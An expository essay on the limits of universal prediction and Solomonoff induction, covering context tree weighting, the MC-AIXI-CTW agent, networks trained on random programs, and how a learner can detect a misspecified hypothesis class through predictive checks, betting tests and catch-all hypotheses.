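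Goldberg and colleagues compare five learning tasks, from universal extrapolation down to guessing yes-or-no labels slightly better than chance when known programs choose both the rule and the examples. If secure cryptography exists, none of the five has a fast general method. They add that this is consistent with the success of machine learning, because current methods are not known to learn everything that a small circuit can compute. The result rules out guarantees that cover all such sources, but fast learners may still do well on narrower classes.

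### Easy to evaluate, hard to sample from

The generator is a hypothesis that is easy to sample from but hard to evaluate. Anyone can pick a random seed and produce a typical sequence, but calculating the probability of a given sequence means searching the seeds.

Goldberg and colleagues discuss a related problem in which the learner receives the source's program, which produces examples with yes-or-no labels. Even with this program, the learner may be unable to predict the label of a particular example. It can generate as many labelled examples as it likes, but to predict that label it would have to find random bits that make the program produce that example. Goldberg and colleagues show that fast learning is possible for all such sources if and only if a certain variant of one-way functions does not exist.

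A hypothesis can also be easy to evaluate but hard to sample from. Suppose h is a one-way function that turns each 256-bit string into a different 256-bit string. In every round, the world generates a random string b and shows the learner a = h(b), then b. The probability of a complete round is easy to calculate, since it is 2^(−256) if h(b) = a and zero otherwise. But no fast learner can find b from a, although it could quickly check a proposed b.

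The hypothesis has a log loss of 256 bits per round when evaluated on complete rounds. A fast learner that has to forecast one symbol at a time loses nearly 512 bits per round, because it can't predict b any better than it can predict a. If b came first, the same learner could calculate a from it and would lose only 256 bits.

This gap can also lead an agent to make bad decisions. Suppose that after seeing a, the agent can pay half a unit for a bet that pays one unit if the next string b satisfies h(b) = a. The bet always pays. But an agent that estimates its value by trying random strings for b will almost never find the one that fits, so it will judge the bet worthless and decline it. An agent that forecasts the payments directly would soon learn from past rounds to accept. Forecasting payments works for bets, but it is less clear what an agent should do if its plans depend on the details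 of b.

A learner could use hypotheses that assign probabilities only to complete records instead of forecasting symbol by symbol. To compare these hypotheses partway through a record, it would have to sum each one's probabilities over all the ways the record might continue. With 256 bits still to come, each sum has 2²⁵⁶ terms, and in general there is no shortcut.

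## Practical approximations and the assumptions they bring back

Running every short program takes far too long, so practical approximations of the universal prior avoid doing so. One approach averages over a smaller class of hypotheses, arranged so that the exact average can be calculated quickly. Another trains a neural network on the output of random programs. Both give fast forecasts but lose the universal prior's guarantee, which covers every computable source.

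### Averaging over a vast number of trees

*Context tree weighting* is a forecasting method that information theorists developed in the 1990s. Each of its hypotheses uses the last few symbols to determine which coin produces the next one. For example, one hypothesis uses coin A if the last symbol was 1, coin B if the last two symbols were 10, and coin C if they were 00. This hypothesis can be drawn as a tree that splits on the last symbol, then splits the 0 branch again on the symbol before it, with a coin at the end of each branch. The *depth* of a tree is the largest number of past symbols needed to choose a coin, which is two here.

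The learner isn't given the biases of the coins, so it estimates each one from the symbols that followed the same context before. After *a* 0s and *b* 1s, it gives the next 1 a probability of (b + ½)/(a + b + 1), which is close to Laplace's rule. It isn't given the right tree either, so it averages over all trees up to a chosen depth D. Writing down a tree takes one bit for each branching and one for each coin above depth D, and every extra bit halves the tree's weight. With D = 3, the tree with coins A, B and C takes five bits, so its weight is 1/32.

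There are 458,330 trees with a depth of five or less, and for a depth of ten or less the number has 182 digits. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, explain how the method still calculates the exact average. For each context c, meaning a string of recent symbols, let B(c) be the probability that a single coin, with its bias estimated as above, gives to all the symbols that have followed c. The learner then calculates

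P(c) = ½ · B(c) + ½ · P(0c) · P(1c),

where 0c and 1c are the contexts that go back one symbol further than c. If c already has D symbols, P(c) is just B(c). The first term stands for the hypothesis that one coin is enough after c, and the second for all the ways of splitting c further. Multiplying P(0c) by P(1c) pairs every tree for one branch with every tree for the other. The value of P for the empty context is therefore the weighted average over all the trees.

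A new symbol changes these values only for contexts that match the end of the record, and there is one such context of each length from 0 to D. With D = 10, the learner updates 11 contexts and gets the same answer as if it had updated all the trees. The work per symbol is proportional to D, whereas updating each tree separately would take time proportional to 2^(2^D).

Even a depth of one is enough to express the alternating sequence, which no coin could. If we treat the first symbol as given, the learner's total loss is 8.3 bits on the next 100 symbols and 11.6 bits on the next 1,000. The learner with only coins in its class lost 103 and 1,005 bits.

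### A sequence that no depth can handle

In the sequence 00010111, repeated forever, every pair of symbols appears twice per repetition, followed once by a 0 and once by a 1. No tree of depth two can therefore predict the next symbol better than a fair coin, so a learner with D = 2 keeps losing about one bit per symbol, even though the sequence repeats every eight symbols.

A learner with D = 3 soon masters this sequence, because three symbols are enough to fix the next one. But for every D there is a similar sequence that repeats after 2^(D+1) symbols and defeats that depth. There is even a single sequence that defeats every depth. Count in binary and write the numbers one after another:

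1, 10, 11, 100, 101, ... gives 11011100101...

In the long run, all blocks of a given length appear equally often in this sequence, so 0 and 1 are equally common after any context. The learner's loss therefore approaches one bit per symbol for every D. But a few lines of code can print the sequence, so a learner with the universal prior would have a total loss no greater than the length of that program.

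Veness and colleagues give a correspondingly narrower guarantee. It requires that the source have bounded memory and fixed rules, and that D be large enough. The learner's total expected squared error then grows at most logarithmically with the number of observations, so the average error falls to zero. With the universal prior, the total would stay finite if the biases were computable.

### An agent built on context trees

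Veness and colleagues used this method to build MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that replaces AIXI's universal mixture with context trees and its exhaustive planning with sampling. Before each action, the agent simulates hundreds or thousands of possible futures a few steps ahead, and runs more simulations for actions that look promising.

They tested the agent on eight small tasks and a version of Pac-Man. The agent first learned while taking many random actions. They then switched these off and measured its average reward over 5,000 steps. The table shows what it needed for optimal or nearly optimal play on six of the tasks. The memory column gives the context depth in bits divided by the number of bits per step.

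| Task | Steps of experience | Steps that fit in memory | Search time per action (seconds) | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | about 9 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Choosing between two doors, one hiding a tiger | 25,000 | about 9 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Finding the corner of a 4 × 4 grid without seeing it | 25,000 | 24 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | about 3 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
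| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 10,000 | about 5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker, with three cards | 5,000,000 | about 5 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The agent did at least as well as two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every task where Veness and colleagues compared them. Its planning mattered most in a harder version of the tiger task, where the agent can listen for the tiger only while sitting and must stand up before opening a door. There it averaged a reward of 3.97 per step, while a simpler planner using the same forecasts averaged −0.97.

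Pac-Man was much harder. It has about 10⁶⁰ possible states, and the agent could sense only its immediate surroundings and whatever lay in a straight line. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view. This may be partly because the agent could remember fewer than four steps, since each step takes 26 bits and the context depth was 96 bits.

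These were impressive results for 2010, but the tasks suited the method. The tic-tac-toe opponent moved at random, the poker opponent followed a fixed equilibrium strategy, and the rock-paper-scissors opponent never corrected its bias. No mistake was permanent, because each game or search started again. Veness and colleagues also chose the context depth, the planning horizon and the amount of random exploration separately for each task.

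A shorter account of the agent, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), states that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". The longer paper's stated aim is to keep only "some of its generality", which is a better description because the agent's model class leaves out binary counting.

A different hypothesis class would have excluded different data sources. In 2017, Aslanides and colleagues reported experiments with AIXI and knew of no other substantial ones. They considered giving an agent every possible 6 × 6 grid world with two kinds of tile, but they would have run out of memory, because there are 2³⁶ such worlds, or about 70 billion. In one version, they instead told the agent the whole layout except the location of the reward, which left 36 hypotheses. In another, the agent kept a separate estimate for each tile. This made updating very fast and allowed unknown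 layouts, but it relied on the designers' knowledge that the world was a grid of tiles. Context tree weighting is also fast because of an assumption, in its case that only recent symbols matter.

### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to avoid choosing such a convenient class. They generated data by running random programs on universal Turing machines, and trained neural networks to predict the output. They limited the programs' length and running time, with the idea that these limits would rise as networks and computers grow.

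This works in principle because of how log loss behaves. Choosing a program at random and then recording its output is the same as drawing a sequence from the mixture ξ over all the permitted programs. If ρ is the network's forecast, its expected total loss on such sequences is

(entropy of ξ) + D(ξ‖ρ),

where the entropy is the loss that nobody can avoid and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The loss is smallest when the network's forecasts match those of the mixture. A perfectly trained network would therefore forecast like a Bayesian without listing any hypotheses. It would adapt to a new sequence through the symbols it had read, with no change to its parameters. The cost of going through the programs would fall on the training, and each later forecast would be cheap.

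Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that such data can train networks "capable of learning universal prediction strategies". However, a trained network is a computable forecaster, so Putnam's three steps produce a computable sequence that it never learns. The training data also excludes programs that exceed the limits on length and time.

### When nearly perfect is not good enough

Real training also stops short of the minimum loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study what this costs. (They drafted their proofs with AI tools and checked them themselves, but the main construction is simple enough to follow by hand.) Let η be the number of bits by which the network's expected total loss exceeds that of the mixture. For a source with prior weight w, Li and Teng prove that the network's total expected squared error is at most

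1.10 · ( log₂(1/w) + η/w ).

The exact mixture has a limit of 0.69 · log₂(1/w). The network's limit differs mainly in the term η/w, which doubles with every bit of program length. The table shows both limits for a network that is only a hundredth of a bit worse than the mixture over a whole sequence.

| Prior weight of the source | Limit on total error, exact mixture | Limit on total error, network with η = 0.01 |
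|---|---|---|
| 2^(−5) | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| 2^(−10) | 6.9 | 22 |
| 2^(−20) | 13.9 | about 11,500 |
| 2^(−40) | 27.7 | about 12 billion |

A better proof could not remove this term. Suppose one training sequence in 2²⁰ begins with a particular string, and a network predicts the next 10,485 symbols as if they were coin tosses. This adds at most 10,485 bits of loss on each sequence that begins this way, but at most about 0.01 bits on average over all training sequences, so training hardly penalises the mistake. Yet if a source always begins with that string and then continues in a perfectly regular way, the network makes over ten thousand useless forecasts in a row. Li and Teng prove that errors of this order are possible for infinitely many computable sources, but they don't show that networks make them.

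If we instead average over sources drawn at random from the prior, the network's extra error is at most 0.69 · η, or 0.007 in the example. A network can therefore have a very good average score and still make terrible forecasts on some rare sources. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models can do well on benchmarks overall and badly in unusual situations. The universal prior was attractive mainly because its guarantee covered each computable source separately, and a small training error doesn't preserve that guarantee.

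The choice of machine also matters more for a trained network than for the ideal learner. If two machines' program lengths differ by at most c bits, switching between them adds about c bits to the ideal learner's log loss. When a network is trained with one machine's programs and tested with the other's, Li and Teng's limit on the extra average error includes the term 4^c · η, where η is the training error. With c = 10, this term is about a million times the training error.

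One remedy is to train more on the sources that matter. If a fraction λ of the training data comes from a chosen family, the troublesome term for the average over that family becomes η/λ. With λ = 10% and η = 0.01, the term is only 0.1, however rare the family was before. But someone has to choose the family in advance, and this doesn't help with rare sources outside it.

A network trained on a finite number of sequences may assign zero probability to an event it never saw in training, and its log loss is infinite if that event occurs. Li and Teng show that the network's expected divergence from the mixture can therefore be infinite for any finite amount of training data, though its squared error remains under control. Their analysis covers test sequences of the same length as the training sequences, and they leave longer ones as an open problem.

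### Networks that favour simple functions

Neural networks seem to prefer simple rules even before any training. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues of networks that compute Boolean functions, which give a yes or no answer for every combination of yes-or-no inputs. Mingard and colleagues set a network's parameters at random many times and recorded how often each function appeared. Simple functions appeared far more often than complicated ones. The probability of a function f was roughly

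2^(−L(f)),

where L(f) is a measure of complexity based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by replacing repeated pieces with references to earlier ones. A function whose description is ten bits shorter is therefore about a thousand times as likely. Different ways of choosing the random parameters gave similar results, as did other measures of complexity.

Mingard and colleagues suggest that this preference helps explain why large networks predict new cases well, provided that real data also tend to follow simple rules. They also see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff's method, because the network can represent every hypothesis in principle and gives exponentially more weight to simple ones.

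Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but objects to treating this preference as a stand-in for the universal prior. L(f) measures what one kind of compression can detect, although its formula resembles the universal prior's. For example, Lempel–Ziv compression cannot shorten the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, even though a short program can produce that output. Sterkenburg thinks researchers should use the finding to study which kinds of data suit this preference. This reading seems more useful, because the universal prior's guarantees apply only to mixtures that dominate every computable hypothesis.

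### Whether the ideal gives any guidance

Solomonoff accepted that nobody can compute his prior, but thought it could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for methods of induction. Sterkenburg compares this to ideal epistemology, which looks for standards of rationality that no real person can fully meet but that people can try to approach. For a fixed machine, one can approach the universal prior by raising the limits on program length and running time. This adds hypotheses and removes none, and without any limits one gets the full prior back. Sterkenburg grants that this might be a fair picture of how machine learning improves as computers become more powerful, and that the ideal may have inspired some of the work.

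MC-AIXI-CTW is a practical approximation of AIXI. Veness and colleagues describe AIXI as a principle that defines the best behaviour when computation is unlimited and can guide the design of practical algorithms. Their working agent keeps AIXI's averaging over hypotheses and its preference for short descriptions.

In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth raised a dilemma for people who defend the universal prior in this way. It starts from two standard replies to critics and shows that they conflict:

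1. Universal priors based on different machines can disagree about the next symbol. Defenders reply that the disagreement fades as data accumulate. Each prior dominates the other, so each learner is certain that their forecasts will come together.
2. No program can calculate a universal prior. Defenders reply that people can use computable approximations.
3. Every computable approximation that gives proper probabilities excludes some computable sequence. Putnam's construction produces one, and the probability that the approximation gives to its first n symbols shrinks to zero.
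4. Two approximations can exclude different sequences. Neither then has to dominate the other, and nothing guarantees that their forecasts will come together.

Defenders therefore have to choose between using approximations, which loses them the reply about machines, and relying on convergence, which means defending a method that nobody can use.

On the machine that requires a billion 0s before it will run ordinary programs, a learner with the full prior would predict 010101... as well as any other learner after about a billion symbols. But if we approximate the prior with programs of up to 40 bits, the only ones left are those that copy random bits to the output. A learner using this approximation gives the next symbol a probability of 50%, however much data it sees. A learner with the same limit on an ordinary machine soon becomes almost certain of the next symbol, if the program for the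 alternating sequence fits within the limit.

Accepting only approximations that exclude the same sequences would restore convergence. Neth replies that this rules out some computable sequences in advance, and that the universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary. A defender could also say that the learner's real beliefs are the incomputable ones, and that the approximation is only a way of reporting them. Neth doubts that a physical learner can have an incomputable prior, since everything it does results from its computable approximation.

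If two learners both give the true source a positive weight, both converge to the truth and therefore to each other. They can keep disagreeing only if at least one of them has left out the truth. The dilemma therefore applies exactly when misspecification has come back, and it doesn't imply that approximations will usually disagree.

Sterkenburg's more radical objection is that any computable forecasting method counts as an approximation of the universal prior, because one can always design a universal machine on which the only programs within the limits carry out that method. The learner that treats everything as a fair coin is an example, since it approximates the prior of the machine with the billion 0s. So the advice to approximate the universal prior doesn't exclude any method unless someone first argues for a particular machine. It also gives no way to tell which approximations are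 better in the short run. Sterkenburg thinks it amounts to little more than a recommendation to consider as many hypotheses as possible.

Nobody would choose such a machine, and on a familiar one the advice does rule out the fair-coin learner, but much of the guidance then comes from the machine. Li and Teng show that, even with the machine fixed, a forecaster can be extremely close to the ideal on average and still fail completely on a particular simple source. The ideal is a useful reminder to average over many hypotheses and a useful measure of what a smaller class loses, but a designer cannot use it to decide which sources can safely be left out. With a context tree, the sources left out are at least known to be those that need more memory than the tree has. It is much harder to say which sources a trained network leaves out.

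## How a learner can notice that all its hypotheses are wrong

A learner that can't use every hypothesis can start with a small class and enlarge the class when it fails. Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, proposes something like this for machines that learn what people want. In his example, a robot called Robbie tries to learn how much its owner, Harriet, values paperclips and staples. Robbie is certain that a paperclip and a staple are together worth $1 to her, and that the paperclip is worth between 25¢ and 75¢. She actually values a paperclip at 12¢. Robbie offers her four paperclips for a staple, and she refuses. Even if a paperclip were worth only 25¢, she would be turning down $1 of paperclips to keep a 75¢ staple, so Robbie concludes that she made a mistake. The mistake is smallest if a paperclip is worth 25¢, so as Harriet keeps refusing, Robbie becomes certain of that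 value.

Russell's advice is to "always allocate some probability, however small, to preferences that are logically possible". This is easy if the preference is a single number, since Robbie can spread its prior over all numbers, including negative ones. It is harder if Harriet values paperclips at 12¢ on weekdays and 80¢ at weekends, or if she cares about something nobody thought to list, such as the colour of the sky. Russell suggests that when the things Robbie knows about can't explain her decisions, Robbie can infer that something else matters to her and try to work out what, though he knew of no working example.

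Rohin Shah's summary of the book in the *Alignment Newsletter* the same year describes a more definite scheme. The learner never gives a hypothesis a probability of zero. It starts with fairly simple hypotheses, adds more as these get worse at explaining the data, and ends "(perhaps)" at the universal prior. Russell's passage on the problem does not mention the universal prior, and the book's index has no entry for it or for Solomonoff. Another review, *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, says only that the learner should "(somehow)" be able to add features it did not know about.

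Shah thinks the scheme could work in principle, but worries that it may take too much computation and finds it unclear how it would deal with human preferences that change over time. Approximating the universal prior does take a lot of computation, which supports the first worry. The second is partly about predicting how preferences change, and the class could include hypotheses under which they change in some regular way. But someone also has to decide whether a machine should serve a person's present preferences or her later ones, and her past choices don't determine the answer.

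To carry out the scheme, a learner has to notice that its hypothesis class is failing, find new hypotheses and decide how much probability to give them. The posterior doesn't help it notice the failure.

### Why the posterior gives no warning

Suppose Robbie expects Harriet to make a 25¢ mistake one time in ten. Five refusals in a row then have a probability of 1 in 100,000 under Robbie's best hypothesis and less under all the others, so Robbie only becomes surer of 25¢. A person would start to wonder whether the refusals were mistakes at all.

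In the last step of Bayes' rule, the learner divides the results by their sum so that they add up to one. That sum is the probability that the class of hypotheses as a whole gave to the data, and it is the only number in the calculation that shows how badly the whole class has done. The posterior leaves this information out. If every hypothesis had given the data a thousand times less probability, the posterior would be the same.

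Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, point out that a Bayesian learner expects to find the truth even when its hypothesis class leaves it out. By a classical theorem, a Bayesian learner's prior assigns probability one to the learner converging to the truth. A learner whose hypotheses are all wrong therefore assigns probability zero to the data on which it would fail.

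To add a hypothesis called "none of the above", a learner would have to specify what probability it gives to the data, because Bayes' rule uses that probability. But nobody can say what an unspecified alternative predicts. If it gives every sequence of n tosses a probability of 2^(−n), it is the same as the fair-coin hypothesis. Gelman and Shalizi add that even if one could calculate the probability, including such a hypothesis would generally change the posterior a great deal.

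### Comparing the loss with what the class expects

When Bayes' rule rescales the learner's beliefs to sum to one, it divides out the total probability that the hypotheses gave the data. The learner can keep that number, whose negative logarithm is its log loss. Each hypothesis implies how much log loss to expect if it is true, so the learner can compare its actual loss with that.

This works well for the learner that became certain of a bias of 0.6 after 1,000 tosses of a fair coin with 500 heads. If the bias were 0.6, that hypothesis would have an expected total loss of about 971 bits, with a standard deviation of 9. The actual loss is 1,029 bits. A coin with a bias of 0.6 would produce so few heads only about once in ten billion runs. Robbie would get a warning too, because each refusal adds 3.3 bits to the loss of its best hypothesis, compared with an expected loss of 0.47 bits per offer.

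Suppose the learner's only hypothesis is a fair coin and the data are 010101... The hypothesis gives every sequence of n tosses the same probability, so its loss is exactly one bit per toss on this sequence and on any other, including a thousand heads in a row. The expected loss under the hypothesis is also one bit per toss, so comparing the two never shows that the hypothesis is wrong. Such a comparison can show that the data are harder to predict than the class implies, but it can't reveal a pattern in data that the class models as noise.

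### Predictive checks

Statisticians have a more flexible method, which Gelman and Shalizi trace to George Box and Donald Rubin. It compares the real data with data that the fitted model would produce:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random from the posterior.
2. Use it to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one.
3. Repeat this many times, and calculate some chosen feature T for each simulated data set and for the real one.

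The *p-value* is the share of simulated data sets in which T is at least as large as in the real data. If it is tiny, the model hardly ever produces a T as large as the one in the real data.

Suppose T counts how many times the symbol changes in the alternating sequence. It changes 19 times in 20 tosses, which has a probability of 1 in 524,288 for a fair coin. If T instead counts the 1s, it equals 10, as expected from a fair coin, so whether the check detects the problem depends on which feature T measures.

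Gelman and Shalizi usually check models with graphs rather than p-values. For example, in a study of how income affected American voters' choices, Gelman and his colleagues first assumed that the effect was the same in every state. Graphs of the survey results against the fitted curves showed that it was not. When they let the effect vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election they looked at ethnic groups as well, and the improved model failed too, so they had to expand it again.

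In another study, Gelman and Gary King asked which party benefits when a state redraws its electoral districts. The usual model assumes that redistricting shifts the balance by a constant amount. A graph contradicted this assumption, and the replacement model showed that the main effect of redistricting was to reduce bias towards either party. The researchers did not discover the problem in either study by calculating the probabilities of competing models.

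According to Gelman and Shalizi, such checks make it possible to reject a model without a specific alternative. They compare this to physics around 1900, when the orbit of Mercury, the photoelectric effect and other anomalies showed that Newtonian physics had serious problems before anyone had developed relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

Passing a check proves little unless the check would probably have caught the error. Statisticians disagree about whether checks based on the posterior have enough power to catch errors. One difficulty is that the model has already been fitted to the data being checked. If a learner that allows every coin bias sees 90% heads, its simulated data will also have about 90% heads, so the model will pass a check that counts heads.

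In *Comment*, Gelman (2008) assumes from the start that the model is wrong and uses checks to understand how it differs from the data, rather than to achieve a particular rate of false alarms. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* is the main statement of this approach, which Gelman himself considers underdeveloped, according to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019). The approach suits a statistician who can look at a graph and think about it, but a machine that has to decide by itself when to enlarge its class of hypotheses needs a rule with some limit on how often it raises false alarms.

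### Betting against the hypothesis

Betting provides such a rule. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets on each symbol at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis P were true. For a fair coin, a stake on the right symbol doubles, and a stake on the wrong one is lost. The bettor can't borrow, so its wealth never falls below zero. A good bettor can grow rich if P is false, but no strategy for betting and stopping guarantees a profit if P is true. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) treats the bettor's wealth at any moment as a measure of the evidence against P.

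In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved a limit on the bettor's luck, now called *Ville's inequality*. If P is true, then

probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α ≤ α.

Suppose the bettor stops as soon as its wealth reaches 1/α. No stopping rule can give fair bets a positive expected profit, so the bettor's expected wealth is still at most one. If its wealth reached 1/α with a probability greater than α, its expected wealth would exceed one, so that probability is at most α.

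With α = 0.05, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) stresses that the 5% limit holds however long the game lasts. The learner can therefore check its wealth after every symbol. An ordinary 5% test doesn't allow this. Someone who repeats a standard test for fairness after every coin toss, and stops at the first significant result, will eventually reject fairness even if the coin is fair.

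A bettor that expects alternation doesn't bet on the first toss, then always stakes everything on a change of symbol. The table shows what happens on 010101... when the hypothesis is a fair coin.

| Tosses | Expected and actual loss (bits) | Chance that a fair coin changes every time | Bettor's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | – | 1 |
| 6 | 6 and 6 | 1 in 32 | 32 |
| 11 | 11 and 11 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 |
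| 21 | 21 and 21 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

The alarm sounds on the sixth toss, whereas comparing losses would never raise an alarm. This bettor's false alarm rate is only 1 in 32, or about 3%, because its wealth jumps from 16 to 32 without stopping at 20. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains how someone who can calculate such gaps and fixes the length of the game in advance can sometimes set the alarm below 20 and still keep the false alarm rate within 5%.

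A learner usually has many hypotheses, and a bet may do well against one of them and badly against another. To reject them all, the learner needs a measure of evidence that never exceeds the wealth of a fair bet against any single member of the class. *Betting on Bets* (2026) uses this as an equivalent definition of an *e-process*. In the coin example, we can calculate the bettor's wealth against every possible bias and take the smallest. After 11 symbols of 010101..., the smallest wealth is about 978, against a bias of 5/11. So the bettor can reject the whole infinite class of coins almost as quickly as it can reject the fair coin alone.

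### What the bettor already has to know

Ville also proved that bets can in principle expose any failure. An event has probability zero under P exactly when some betting strategy's wealth grows to infinity whenever the event happens. *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes* (2022) extends this result to classes of hypotheses, and *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that the extension needs e-processes because a single fair bet is not enough. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable strategy exists, so someone still has to choose it.

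Choosing a bet amounts to choosing a hypothesis. For any strategy that bets at fair odds, multiply the bettor's wealth on each sequence x by the probability that P gives to x:

Q(x) = P(x) · wealth(x).

Multiplying the probability P(x) of each sequence x by the bettor's wealth after x gives a new set of probabilities, Q(x), that add up to one. For the first 11 symbols of 010101..., P(x) is 2^(−11) and the wealth is 1,024, so Q(x) is one half. The bettor's implicit hypothesis is therefore "the symbols alternate, and either may come first". Since the wealth equals Q(x)/P(x), its logarithm is the regret of P against Q. An alarm set off when the wealth reaches 20 means that someone using P has lost 4.3 bits more than someone using Q.

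The same is true of predictive checks when the class has a single hypothesis P. A check that rejects P on a set of sequences with total probability 5% under P is equivalent to one large bet that pays 20 units on those sequences and nothing on the rest. Its hidden hypothesis is P restricted to those sequences. Gelman and Shalizi say that a check needs no specific alternative, and they are right that nobody has to write one down or believe it. But a person who counts changes of symbol has already thought of a way the coin hypothesis might be wrong.

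Sometimes the learner's own hypotheses are enough to show that all of them are wrong. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiment, we can treat the mixture of all the hypotheses as a bettor against the best one. The mixture wins an amount that would have been nearly impossible if that hypothesis had been true. On the alternating sequence, no mixture of coins could win that much against the best coin.

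A bettor can cover every computable pattern by using the universal prior M as its hidden hypothesis. If the shortest program for 010101... has 20 bits, this bettor has a wealth of at least 32 after 25 symbols. But the bettor is incomputable, and Putnam's argument rules out a computable replacement. For any program that calculates the bets against the fair coin, there is a computable sequence on which the bettor never makes money.

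Detecting a pattern late is easier than betting on it in time. A computer can run every program a little at a time, compare the outputs with the past record, and sound an alarm when a program of ℓ bits has printed the record's first ℓ + 5 symbols. If the record comes from fair coin tosses, a given program does this with probability at most 2^(−ℓ−5), so the probability of a false alarm from any program is at most 1/32. Every sequence that a program can print will eventually set off the alarm, but the learner can't know how long that will take, so the lack of an alarm never shows that there is no pattern.

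The wait is also far too long in practice unless the program is short. If secure cryptography exists, any faster method would miss the output of secure pseudorandom generators.

### Using a few cheap tests

Defenders of gradual expansion can reply that a learner does not need to catch every pattern, because a few tests that take little computation may catch most of the failures that matter. Gelman and Shalizi similarly recommend asking which errors would spoil the conclusions one cares about and designing checks sensitive to those errors. For example, Robbie could compare Harriet's apparent mistakes on weekdays and weekends without first working out what paperclips are worth to her on each.

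The mathematics of betting supports this reply in two ways. First, a test can work even if it describes the true rule only roughly. Suppose a bettor bets as if the symbol changed with a probability of 75%. Its wealth grows by half at each change and halves at each repetition, so it will grow rich on any sequence in which the symbol changes more than about 63% of the time, whatever the exact rule. On 010101..., it raises the alarm at the ninth toss.

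Second, running many tests at once delays the alarm only a little. A learner can divide the initial unit of money equally among 100 bettors, one of which bets on alternation, and sound the alarm when their combined wealth reaches 20. The false alarm rate is still at most 5%. Even if the other 99 bettors lose everything, the alarm sounds on the twelfth toss instead of the sixth.

Doctors use a simple test of this kind when they notice that their patients don't fit the diseases they know. Suppose disease A causes a cough but no headache, disease B causes a headache but no cough, and a patient has both symptoms. A doctor who considers only these diseases must conclude that the patient has both. If each disease affects one patient in a hundred, independently of the other, this should happen once in 10,000 patients. The chance of seeing three such patients among the next hundred would then be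 about one in six million. A doctor who sees three should suspect a new disease, even with no idea what causes it. Patients who don't get better after the standard treatment, or who are unusually hard to classify, are also a warning.

With enough data, though, a test will also reject hypotheses whose errors don't matter. Gelman and Shalizi say that every model used in social science is false and that enough data would reject any of them. If a coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, a bettor who knows this will reject the fair-coin hypothesis after around 1.5 million tosses, even though that hypothesis would work well for almost any purpose. The learner should therefore also look at how fast the bettor's wealth grows. The bettor gains one bit per toss on the alternating sequence, which is all of the avoidable loss, but only about three millionths of a bit per toss on the slightly biased coin.

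The reply seems right for failures that resemble ones people have seen before. It is harder to establish that a few tests catch most of the failures that matter, because a failure that no test catches usually leaves no record. The studies of voting and redistricting went well partly because the researchers knew their subject and which graphs to draw. A machine that enlarges its class of hypotheses by itself would have to get that knowledge from its designers or from its own earlier failures.

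## How much probability a newly added hypothesis should get

*Expansion* means adding hypotheses to the class after learning has begun. Suppose an alarm has sounded and someone proposes a new hypothesis that might explain the data. The learner has to give it a probability, but Bayes' rule only moves probability among hypotheses that already have some.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate the problem with a food inspector who wants to know whether a restaurant takes precautions against salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless. She tests five dishes with strips she trusts completely, and all five test positive. The probability of this is 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and 1 in 3,125 for a careless one. If she started with equal priors, the odds that the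 kitchen is careless are now 3.2 million to 1.

But five positives out of five would be very surprising even in a careless kitchen. The inspector begins to wonder whether the strips were contaminated, which would make every test come out positive. She has never given this hypothesis a probability, and now she has to decide what its probability should be.

### Probability held in reserve

The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that a learner should consider only seriously proposed hypotheses, plus a *catch-all*, the hypothesis that none of the others is true. A new hypothesis then gets its probability from the catch-all, and the old hypotheses keep theirs. John Earman later called this "shaving off". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* give the example of a newly discovered disease, which moves from the catch-all to the explicit possible causes of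 patients' symptoms.

The main objection is that the catch-all makes no predictions, so the learner can't update it by Bayes' rule. It is also unclear how large the reserve should be. Barnard (2015) argues in *The “catch-all” factor*, a reprint of remarks from a 1962 discussion, that the probabilities of hypotheses add up to one only if the list is complete, and that nobody can write a complete list. Shimony himself preferred not to give the catch-all a number.

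The probability reserved for theories not yet proposed needs a numerical value, because otherwise nobody can tell how much is left to give a new theory. But the reserve then shrinks each time a theory is added, and Earman worried that later theories would eventually start with too little probability to stand "much of a fighting chance".

How serious this is depends on how fast the learner uses up the reserve. Suppose the reserve is one half. If each new hypothesis gets half of what is left, the tenth gets 1/2,048 and the thousandth gets 2^(−1001). The learner could instead give the nth new hypothesis a fraction 1/(n(n+1)) of the original reserve. These fractions also add up to one, but the tenth hypothesis gets 1/220 and the thousandth about one in two million. The thousandth then starts with a handicap of about 21 bits instead of 1,001, and a good hypothesis can soon make up 21 bits.

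### Open-minded Bayesianism

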